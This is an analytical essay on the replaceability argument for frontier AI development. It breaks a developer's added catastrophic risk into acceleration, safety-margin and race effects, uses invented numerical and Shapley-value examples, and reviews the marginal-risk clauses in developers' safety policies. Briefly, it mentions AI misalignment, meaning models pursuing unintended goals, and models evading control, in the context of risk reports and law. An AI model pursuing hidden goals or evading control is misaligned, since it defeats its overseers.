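# How much one frontier AI developer adds to catastrophic risk: acceleration, safety margin and race effects

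## The claim that someone else would build it anyway

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many people who run or work for these companies think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One reason they give for building it anyway is that rivals would build equivalent systems if they didn't. If this replaceability claim is true, a single developer adds almost nothing to the danger, however dangerous the technology is. Whether it is true depends on what "equivalent" covers, because systems with the same abilities can be built at different times, with different amounts of care, and in an industry that is racing more or less intensely.

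### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

The paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "frontier AI developers" only for organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, not for firms that only build products on top of them. A start-up that sells a legal assistant running on another company's model would not count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a threshold based on computing power. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law, and names Meta and Microsoft alongside the three above. That small number matters to the replaceability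 claim because, if one company left, about four to seven would remain.

Definitions of catastrophe vary widely. SB 53 defines it as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires at least 100 million deaths, two million times SB 53's figure of 50, or something comparably bad. Anthropic's voluntary risk framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives no number and refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The dispute over replaceability is mostly about the upper end of this range.

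The Californian definition excludes harm from information that anyone could already find, in much the same form, in a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer may therefore leave out harm from information that a library would have supplied, but the exclusion does not cover information that only a rival's model would have supplied.

Nobody has measured how likely a catastrophe is, and the published figures are personal judgements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his remark with dismay. The worry is common outside the companies too. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) reports a 2024 survey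 of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

### How monthly hazard becomes a probability

A developer may change when the danger occurs, which a single percentage for the whole future doesn't show. It therefore helps to work with hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet.

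With an invented hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

Cumulative hazard, written H, is the danger added up over a period. Twelve months at 0.01 a month gives an H of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. For H = 0.12, this is 11.3 percent, compared with 11.4 percent by the multiplication above. The two differ slightly because the formula spreads the danger evenly through each month instead of applying it once a month. By the same formula, Amodei's 10 to 25 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of roughly 0.11 to 0.29.

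The calculation uses H because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added across months. Adding 10 percent a month over twelve months gives 120 percent, which is impossible as a probability but valid as a cumulative hazard of 1.2. The formula converts that hazard into a probability of about 70 percent.

This arithmetic also slightly supports the developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one company's systems contribute 0.05 to H. In an otherwise safe world, the company raises the probability of catastrophe by 4.9 percentage points. If others already contribute 1.2, it raises the probability by only 1.5 points, because in many of the cases where its systems would have caused a catastrophe, someone else's already had. The company adds less risk when others add more, but it still adds some. The replaceability claim needs a separate argument that the added risk is zero or close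 to it.

### The claim at its strongest, and what it assumes

The claim depends on other companies replacing a developer that leaves. Several companies can train frontier models. When one leaves, its customers need another supplier, its researchers look for other jobs and its investors look for other companies, so the remaining companies gain the means to do most of what it would have done. On this account, they were already going about as fast as they could, so the world faces the same hazard each month with or without the developer. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Elon Musk explaining in June 2025 why he had stopped dragging his feet on AI: "it's happening whether I do it or not". People outside the industry also accept the premise. In September 2026 Senator John Cornyn told developers that they were free to slow down but that their competitors would not, as Huang and Isaac reported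 in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*.

The replacement world is the world as it would be if the developer exited, slowed or had never existed, with everyone else free to respond. The claim that someone else would build it anyway implies "we add no risk" only if, in that world, dangerous capabilities would arrive on the same date, the developers building them would be equally careful, and rivals would behave as they do now.

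The assumption that another developer would have built the same systems by the same dates sets the acceleration effect to zero. This effect is the change in risk because capabilities arrive earlier through the developer's research, its published ideas, and the money and staff it draws into the field. Someone else might have built the systems eight months later, which is a long time if people would have used it to prepare. The assumption is easier to believe if the 'replacement world' is one where the company shuts tomorrow than if it is one where the company never opened. Shutting tomorrow might delay things very little, because the company's published ideas and the investors it attracted would remain in the field. The same systems could still have come much later if the company had never opened.

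The replacement-level developer is whoever would hold the missing company's place at the frontier. If it would be equally careful, the company's safety margin effect is zero. The replacement is rarely one identifiable rival. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, noticed the same difficulty with individual jobs. Whoever would have been hired instead of a person would have left a post for somebody else to fill, and so on down a chain. The difference that person makes is the sum over the whole chain, not only the comparison with the first substitute. A missing AI company would likewise leave its share of the work to a mix of firms, some more careful than it and some less.

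Many defenders of frontier work argue that their replacements would be worse, not that replacing them would change nothing. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, that companies need a lead over trailing firms to take costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the firms that caught up would take bigger risks. This may well be right, but unlike the replaceability argument, it implies that the developer makes a difference for the better. A company that claims credit for being safer than its substitutes has accepted being judged by its effects, so it must also account for how it changes the timing of AI development and the behavior of its rivals.

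Assuming that rivals behave the same with or without the developer sets the race effect to zero. The race effect is the change in risk because rivals shift resources between speed and safety in response to the developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, show how easy this effect is to overlook. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does. With illustrative payoffs that only rank the outcomes, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This argument takes the opponent's move as given, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that an actor can influence whether its opponent races. The same holds for companies if a strong release by one pushes the others to hurry.

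The three effects could still cancel out. A developer might bring a capability forward by some months but offset the added risk by being more careful than its substitutes, making its net contribution small. Showing this would require estimates of each effect's size, and the replaceability claim doesn't provide them.

A developer's share of the total risk can be small and still be high by the standards of other fields. Suppose, using invented figures, that the total probability of catastrophe were 10 percent and one developer accounted for a hundredth of it. That developer's share would be 1 in 1,000. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The developer's share would be a hundred times that limit, and the disaster would be far worse than a bridge failure.

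### A gas fitter's version

Suppose a town has four gas fitters, and a homeowner asks one of them to replace an old boiler. The fitter reasons, correctly, that if she turns the job down, one of the other three will do it.

But the other three are busy, so the new boiler would go in five weeks later. The delay might prevent a leak if the manufacturer recalls a faulty valve during those weeks, but it would do harm if the old boiler fails in the meantime. Either way, her decision affects the danger by changing when the new boiler is installed.

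If a pipe fitter turns down a job, whoever takes it will test the joints more or less thoroughly than she would. Suppose she also wins jobs by promising to finish in one day where others take two, and her competitors start promising one day as well and skip the pressure test to manage it. Her promise has then affected the safety of houses she never worked on. Knowing that someone else would have done her job is therefore not enough to judge the difference she makes.

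Philosophers have long known this argument. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, takes two examples from the discussion around the philosopher Jonathan Glover. In one, a chemist considers a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that another chemist would otherwise take. In the other, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them himself. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the villager he would have shot dies either way. A frontier developer's position resembles the chemist's, where the alternative is much less certain because somebody has to find the other chemist, who may be slower or more scrupulous.

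Glover (1975) defended the view that only consequences matter in such cases, so he could not dismiss "it makes no difference" on principle. But he wrote in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* that acts of moral independence have a consequence people forget. They "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A refusal can change what other people do, and assuming that rivals would act the same regardless rules this out.

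### Who relies on the claim and who rejects it

Companies that pursue safety while building at the frontier rely most on the claim that someone else would build it anyway. Huang and Isaac report that people at these companies often say that progress is inevitable and that they are best suited to build AI safely. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Critics answer that the claim would excuse almost anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects outright the idea that a harmful act becomes acceptable because somebody else would do it. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting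 responsibly.

Even if the claim is true, it applies only to one developer acting alone. It is not a reason to oppose a speed limit on every developer, because that limit would also bind the developers who would otherwise take its place. So a company can consistently refuse to stop by itself and still ask everyone to slow down. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so.

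Some critics hold that helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong even if the outcome would be the same without you, so evidence about rivals could not change their minds. Others think the outcome would be different. Mowshowitz makes both arguments. On the second, he finds it obvious that racing uses up time the world could have spent preparing, and says the remaining question is "how much time and how valuable is that time".

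## Defining and adding up the three effects

Mowshowitz's question about lost time concerns only the acceleration effect. Adding that effect to the safety margin and race effects requires measuring all three as changes in the probability of catastrophe, with a rule for deciding which changes belong to which effect. It also requires an assumption about what the world would be like without the developer, and that assumption can determine whether the total is an increase or a decrease in risk.

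### Risk with and without the developer

The risk of catastrophe is a function R(T, s, q), where T is the date on which some dangerous capability arrives, s is how careful the companies at the frontier are, and q is how hard the developer's rivals race. Nobody knows the exact form of R, but separating the three effects doesn't require it.

Call the values in the world with the developer T₁, s₁ and q₁, and the values in the replacement world T₀, s₀ and q₀. The developer's contribution to risk is R(T₁, s₁, q₁) − R(T₀, s₀, q₀). To divide it, start from the replacement world and change one value at a time:

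- Acceleration effect: R(T₁, s₀, q₀) − R(T₀, s₀, q₀)
- Safety margin effect: R(T₁, s₁, q₀) − R(T₁, s₀, q₀)
- Race effect: R(T₁, s₁, q₁) − R(T₁, s₁, q₀)

In the sum of these lines, R(T₁, s₀, q₀) and R(T₁, s₁, q₀) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the total. This telescoping sum is exact for any R, even if the effects strengthen or weaken one another.

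The intermediate worlds are imaginary. For instance, R(T₁, s₀, q₀) describes a world where capabilities arrive as early as they do with the developer, even though the developer is absent and its rivals feel no pressure from it. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they attribute shares of a disease to several risk factors. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, report the criticism that estimates which eliminate one factor while the other stays fixed "do not represent realistic scenarios". This criticism applies to the three effects but not to their total, which compares two worlds that could both exist.

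### Keeping acceleration and race effects apart

T and q are connected. If a rival moves researchers from safety to capabilities, it races harder and its capabilities arrive sooner. An analyst who enters the earlier date under acceleration and the rival's shift under the race effect counts the same months twice.

Double counting of this kind can produce totals above 100 percent, because a case that needs two causes can count in full under each. Mason and Tu describe a study of a childhood brain tumour that attributed 55.8 percent of cases to birthweight and 52.1 percent to the mother's consumption of processed lunchmeat. Those shares add up to 107.9 percent, though the two factors together accounted for only 79.1 percent of cases.

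The developer causes acceleration when it increases the resources in the field, and a race effect when it changes how rivals divide their resources between speed and safety. Any months saved by the new split also count as a race effect, so T is the date on which the capability would arrive if rivals had kept their old split.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival spends 80 units on speed and 20 on safety. The developer's success excites investors, who give the rival another 50 units. At the old split, the rival would spend 120 on speed and 30 on safety, but it feels pressed and spends 135 on speed and 15 on safety. Acceleration is the change from 80 and 20 to 120 and 30, and its ten extra units of safety spending count in the developer's favour. The race effect is the change from 120 and 30 to 135 and 15. Spending on speed rises by 55 units in total, 40 from acceleration and 15 from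 the race effect. Entering all 55 under acceleration and then adding the race effect would count the 15 twice and give 70.

Two economic models show the difference between acceleration and the race effect more clearly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models an industry in which every additional company brings its own computing power, which counts as acceleration. He contrasts this with a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which counts as a race effect. A real company that enters the field probably causes some of both.

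### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer closes today, and in the world without it the cumulative hazard H is 0.40, which corresponds to a 33.0 percent probability of catastrophe. Three things change if the company stays open:

- Capabilities arrive two months earlier. Each month lost raises the hazard by 6 percent, compounded continuously, so H is multiplied by e^(0.06 × 2), or 1.127.
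- The company is more careful than its replacement would be, which multiplies H for the whole industry by 0.85.
- Rivals shift resources from safety to speed, which multiplies H by 1.10.

| Change, in order | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Step, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement world | 0.400 | 33.0% | |
| Two months earlier | 0.451 | 36.3% | +3.3 |
| More careful company | 0.383 | 31.8% | −4.5 |
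| Rivals race harder | 0.422 | 34.4% | +2.6 |

The company adds 1.4 percentage points to catastrophic risk even though it is safer than its replacement. Being safer lowers the risk by 4.5 points, but acceleration and race effects raise it by almost 6. Reporting only the reduction or only the increase would misrepresent the company's total effect.

The 6 percent is an assumption, and the true value depends mainly on how much safety work would get done in the extra month. It is a percentage of the hazard, whereas Gan defines the value of a month as the absolute reduction in H. At a hazard of 0.40, a 6 percent reduction is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points a month in his units.

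### The order of the steps

The table changes the date first, then carefulness, then the race, but the reverse order is also reasonable. Starting again from 33.0 percent, the harder race adds 2.6 points, the safety margin subtracts 4.4 and the two lost months add 3.2. The total is still 1.4 points because both calculations begin and end in the same worlds, but the safety margin now lowers risk slightly less than in the table, and the lost months raise it slightly less.

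The order in which the effects are added matters because each factor multiplies the hazard left by the ones before it. A 15 percent cut removes more when the hazard has already grown, and converting hazard to probability changes the result a little more. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) shows that order makes no difference when the inputs simply add up but can matter when they combine in any other way. In this example the logarithms of the factors do add up (0.120 for acceleration, −0.163 for the safety margin and 0.095 for the race), so every order gives the same split on that scale. But few people think about danger in logarithms of hazard, and the method works only because the example assumes that the size of each factor doesn't depend on the others.

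Three changes can come in six orders. These are the steps in percentage points:

| Order | Acceleration | Safety margin | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, safety, race | +3.33 | −4.46 | +2.56 |
| Acceleration, race, safety | +3.33 | −4.70 | +2.81 |
| Safety, acceleration, race | +3.02 | −4.15 | +2.56 |
| Safety, race, acceleration | +3.20 | −4.15 | +2.38 |
| Race, acceleration, safety | +3.51 | −4.70 | +2.63 |
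| Race, safety, acceleration | +3.20 | −4.39 | +2.63 |
| Average | +3.27 | −4.43 | +2.60 |

Every row adds up to 1.44, within 0.01 because of rounding. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasting, makes the general point that changing the inputs in any order accounts for the whole gap exactly, but the amount attributed to each input can change materially with the order.

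The averages in the last row are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced them in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* as a way to credit the members of a group for what they achieve together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes players who arrive in random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player's value is the average amount he adds on arrival. In one example, people own single gloves, and a pair sells for a dollar while an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and one right glove, whoever arrives second adds the whole dollar, so each owner's value is 50 cents.

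*Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) applies the method to causes instead of players. With three causes, each cause's contribution is a weighted average of its effect when it comes first (weight one third), its effect when it comes last (one third), and its effects after each of the other two alone (one sixth each). For acceleration, that is a third of 3.33, a third of 3.20 and a sixth each of 3.02 and 3.51, which gives 3.27. According to Audoly and colleagues, this is the only method that meets their four conditions: the contributions add up to the total, the order of the causes does not affect them, a cause that never changes the outcome gets zero, and scaling or adding outcomes scales or adds the contributions in the same way.

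Weighting all six orders equally is still a choice. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) treats the Shapley value as one of a family of averages that differ only in how much weight each order gets. Mason and Tu would use the causal order where there is one. For example, if smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low birthweight then harms the child, they enter smoking first. There may be a causal order for AI companies too, since rivals react to what a developer has already done, which would put the race effect last. Averaging only the two orders in which it comes last gives +3.18, −4.30 and +2.56.

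None of these choices moves any step in the example by more than about half a point, so uncertainty about the inputs matters far more than the order. The order matters more in Gan's calibrated race model, where competition for a commercial prize explains 91 percent of a gap in risk if he removes it first and 39 percent if he removes it second. It makes sense to give the total first, since it doesn't depend on the order, and to give the parts as ranges when they change a lot with the order.

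### How far a safety margin reaches

The factor of 0.85 in the example represents a 15 percent cut in the hazard from the whole industry. A company's care in training and guarding its own models affects only the hazard from those models, so the company would have to be more than 15 percent safer than its replacement to achieve that cut.

Suppose a third of the hazard would run through the replacement's systems. If the company's systems carry 45 percent less hazard than those would, the industry's hazard falls by a third of 45 percent, which is 15 percent:

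1 − (1/3 × 0.45) = 0.85

Gan assigns each of N companies one Nth of the industry's hazard, so his model implies a share of one third for each of three companies moving at the same speed. He adopts this split as a convention and doesn't measure any company's share. In his model danger also rises with capability, so a company well ahead of the others might carry more. A company with half the hazard would need to be 30 percent safer than its replacement to produce a factor of 0.85, and one with a fifth would need to be 75 percent safer. A company with less than 15 percent of the hazard couldn't produce that factor even if its own systems were perfectly safe.

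If the company in the example accounts for a third of the hazard and is only 15 percent safer than its replacement, the industry's factor is 0.95. With the same two lost months and the same race effect, the probability of catastrophe becomes 37.6 percent, and the company adds 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.4.

If rivals copy a developer's safety methods, those methods could reduce the hazard from the rest of the industry. The developer's record with its own models is not evidence that this happens, because the effect depends on what other companies do.

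### Four replacement worlds

So far, the comparison has been with a world in which the company closes today. People who argue about a developer's effect often have a different alternative in mind, and there are at least four.

If the company had never existed, the field would lack everything it has contributed, and its staff would have worked elsewhere, some of them at rivals. This comparison is useful for judging the founders or deciding whether to start another such company. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it requires working out how years of history would have gone without the company.

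If the company closes now, its past contributions stay in the field. This is the relevant comparison for a board considering whether to shut down.

If the company slows down by some months, it keeps its position and remains as careful as before. No replacement-level developer takes its place, so the safety margin is zero. The frontier is delayed by less than the company is, because rivals keep going.

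If the company stays but is less careful, the date and the race might not change, in which case the only difference is the safety margin. This comparison measures the value of the company's precautions, but not whether the world is better off with the company in it.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to all four. Every row uses the same world with the company, in which the probability of catastrophe is 34.4 percent. The inputs are invented, including the assumption that the company's slowdown moves the frontier back by one month.

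| Replacement world | Months by which the company brings capabilities forward | Safety factor | Race factor | Probability without the company as it is | Company's contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never founded | 8 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 22.6% | +11.8 |
| Closes now | 2 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 33.0% | +1.4 |
| Slows down | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 31.5% | +2.9 |
| Stays, less careful | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 39.1% | −4.7 |

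With these inputs, a critic who says the company has added nearly 12 points and an employee who says its precautions remove nearly 5 are both right, because they are answering different questions. Slowing down reduces risk more than closing does, even though it delays capabilities by half as long, because the careful company is still operating. With a smaller safety margin, closing could reduce risk more.

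A developer's statement that it adds little risk therefore means little until the developer specifies the alternative it is comparing against. A new model can look harmless compared with a competitor's model even if both companies' work has made the world more dangerous than it was two years earlier.

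## What developers' own policies say about marginal risk

Several frontier developers have written rules for when they may consider rivals' models in judging their own. These rules are evidence of which effects a company counts, because they set out what it must consider before going ahead with a dangerous model. Anthropic's unusually detailed rule requires the company to compare its safety practices with those of competitors, but not to estimate how much sooner capabilities arrive because of its work or how rivals respond to it.

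### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment always had an exception for rivals' actions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception widened. In the first version of the policy (September 2023), Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version (October 2024), it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government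 to regulate.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic starts from roughly the safeguards it already has and promises stricter ones only if competitors adopt them too or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Measures such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model have become recommendations for the whole industry.

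Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and lose its own ability to do safety research. This is an argument about the safety margin effect. Amodei (2026) likewise stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many companies can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it. The policy's introduction doesn't weigh the safety margin argument against the time that a pause might gain, or the possibility that rivals would move more slowly if Anthropic weren't competing with them.

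Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, thinks the old commitment did harm even though it never caused a pause. If a model had crossed the next thresholds, Anthropic would have needed security against state-backed thieves, which he believes it could have achieved in time only by halting development, potentially for years. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold, and the evidence didn't rule that out. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but its tests couldn't establish whether they had passed them.

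Karnofsky also predicts that some companies not far behind Anthropic would treat a pause by it as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them recruit staff and raise money. If he is right, Anthropic's absence would make rivals race harder, and its presence would reduce risk through the race effect. But he names no companies and gives no figures, so this is only an informed insider's judgement.

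His critics reply that a company that matches a careless rival's speed gives up some of the caution that was supposed to justify staying in the race. They also object that he treats political support for a slowdown as outside Anthropic's control, when a leading developer could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. The company is still criticized for the lost commitment, which appears in a list of grievances by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos.

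### What Anthropic must show

In a footnote, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks of its own systems are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". To call those risks unavoidable is to assume that rivals' systems would be just as dangerous whatever Anthropic did, which is the point in dispute.

The assumption can greatly change the answer. The invented company in the first section added 0.05 to a cumulative hazard of 1.2 from everyone else, which raised the probability of catastrophe by only 1.5 percentage points. But if 0.2 of that 1.2 exists only because rivals rushed to keep up with the company, the hazard without the company would be 1.0. Its presence then raises the probability from 63.2 to 71.3 percent, or by 8.1 points.

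Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must address four more subjects if Anthropic decides that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and uses marginal risk analysis as part of its justification for going ahead.

| Subject | What Anthropic must describe | Effect it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive landscape | How its current and future capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors | Safety margin |
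| Role in the assessment | How those comparisons entered its judgement of the risk | None directly |
| Benefits | Any benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy | Possible gains from acceleration, but not its cost |
| Advocacy | What it did to warn the public and encourage regulation | None directly |

Even comparing safeguards does not fully measure the safety margin. Anthropic must compare itself with its competitors as they are now, but their current habits formed while they were competing with Anthropic. The replacement-level developer might therefore be more or less careful than these competitors are.

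A comparison of capabilities also doesn't measure how much Anthropic accelerates the frontier. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the frontier without Anthropic might be even further behind, because the rival may have got that far by copying Anthropic's methods or by raising money from investors excited by Anthropic's success.

In the previous section's invented example, a report on the four subjects could accurately describe the 4.5 points of risk that the company's caution removed but omit the 5.9 points that acceleration and the race effect added.

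People at Anthropic recognise the acceleration effect in other contexts. In November 2026 the company redacted an outside assessment to remove details of what was speeding up its research. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The same reasoning applies to what Anthropic has already published or shown in its products, but its marginal risk clause doesn't require the company to describe that effect.

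The advocacy requirement concerns how likely a common rule is, meaning a limit on the speed of development that binds every developer. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed a law that would let regulators block releases and internal training, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But Mowshowitz judged an earlier draft bill, leaked from Anthropic, not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation. Anthropic could list both efforts in a Risk Report, since it must describe its advocacy but doesn't have to show that a common rule became more likely.

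### Who checks the argument

A company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding that the model's marginal risk is small. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive, partly because of this incentive. They argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the exception, it would have been tempted to call the added risk small "even when it wasn't". They prefer that it drop the promise and explain itself openly. The temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still use a small marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, but the policy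 changes how much Anthropic must disclose and who must agree.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the company's directors. If the analysis plays a smaller role, Anthropic must still address the four subjects but does not need the extra approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

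Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This limits its use of the replaceability claim, because it must tell the public that the total risk is large even when it argues that its own share is small. Williams and Freund doubt that such an admission would have as much effect as a pause, because they expect much less public reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release.

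They also complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The company has partly addressed this by letting the Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report, starting with version 3.2 in April 2026. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers models above the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Relying on marginal risk analysis doesn't make a review compulsory, and the change notes for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention the marginal risk clause.

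### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those above the threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The replaceability claim is weakest in this situation because nobody else is about to build the same system, and Anthropic accepts that its own timing matters.

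If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall standard, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

None of the three covers a rival that is both close and careless, which is the case Anthropic uses to justify the whole policy. That may also be the usual case. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and in November 2026 it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

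The appendix is also the part of the policy that comes closest to addressing the race effect. Anthropic hopes that promises like these will help prevent an accidental "race to the bottom". But the promises cover only how Anthropic will respond to its rivals, and Anthropic does not estimate how its own actions affect what they do.

### Whether Anthropic has used the clause

Anthropic seems not to have needed marginal risk analysis yet. In the July policy, it wrote that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on had not yet arisen. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend, in absolute terms. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed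 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. A company that considers the absolute risk low has little use for a marginal argument, though comparisons with rivals may still have played a part in the August report.

This may change soon. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US financial regulator it had met its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to see or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model didn't appear to meet the threshold.

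Above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a state-backed team or a malicious employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to do so itself. If Anthropic can't make that argument and proceeds anyway, it may have to rely on marginal risk analysis for the first time. Its measurements of its own speed would not be enough for that analysis, because they compare Anthropic's progress with an earlier baseline, while the acceleration effect is the difference between the frontier with Anthropic and the frontier without it.

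### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

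That last condition keeps OpenAI safer than the rival it is reacting to, but it doesn't stop standards from falling. If a careless company releases a dangerous model, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above that company's level, and a third company could then cite that decision to justify lowering its own. OpenAI must consider the effect on overall risk, which could include such reactions, but the clause doesn't specifically require it to predict them.

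Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some safeguards have much less value to society if only one company adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may therefore depend on whether other companies do. Anthropic similarly separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, built the comparison into its most serious risk category. A model reached that category only if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario that they couldn't already carry out with existing tools. Companies revise these documents often, but the test in this form has a flaw that affects any version of the replaceability claim. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either model is enough for an attacker to build a weapon. Neither model uniquely enables the attack,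 so each company could conclude that it adds no risk, even though the attack would be impossible if neither had released its model. A Shapley value would assign half of the risk to each company.

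## What a month of delay is worth

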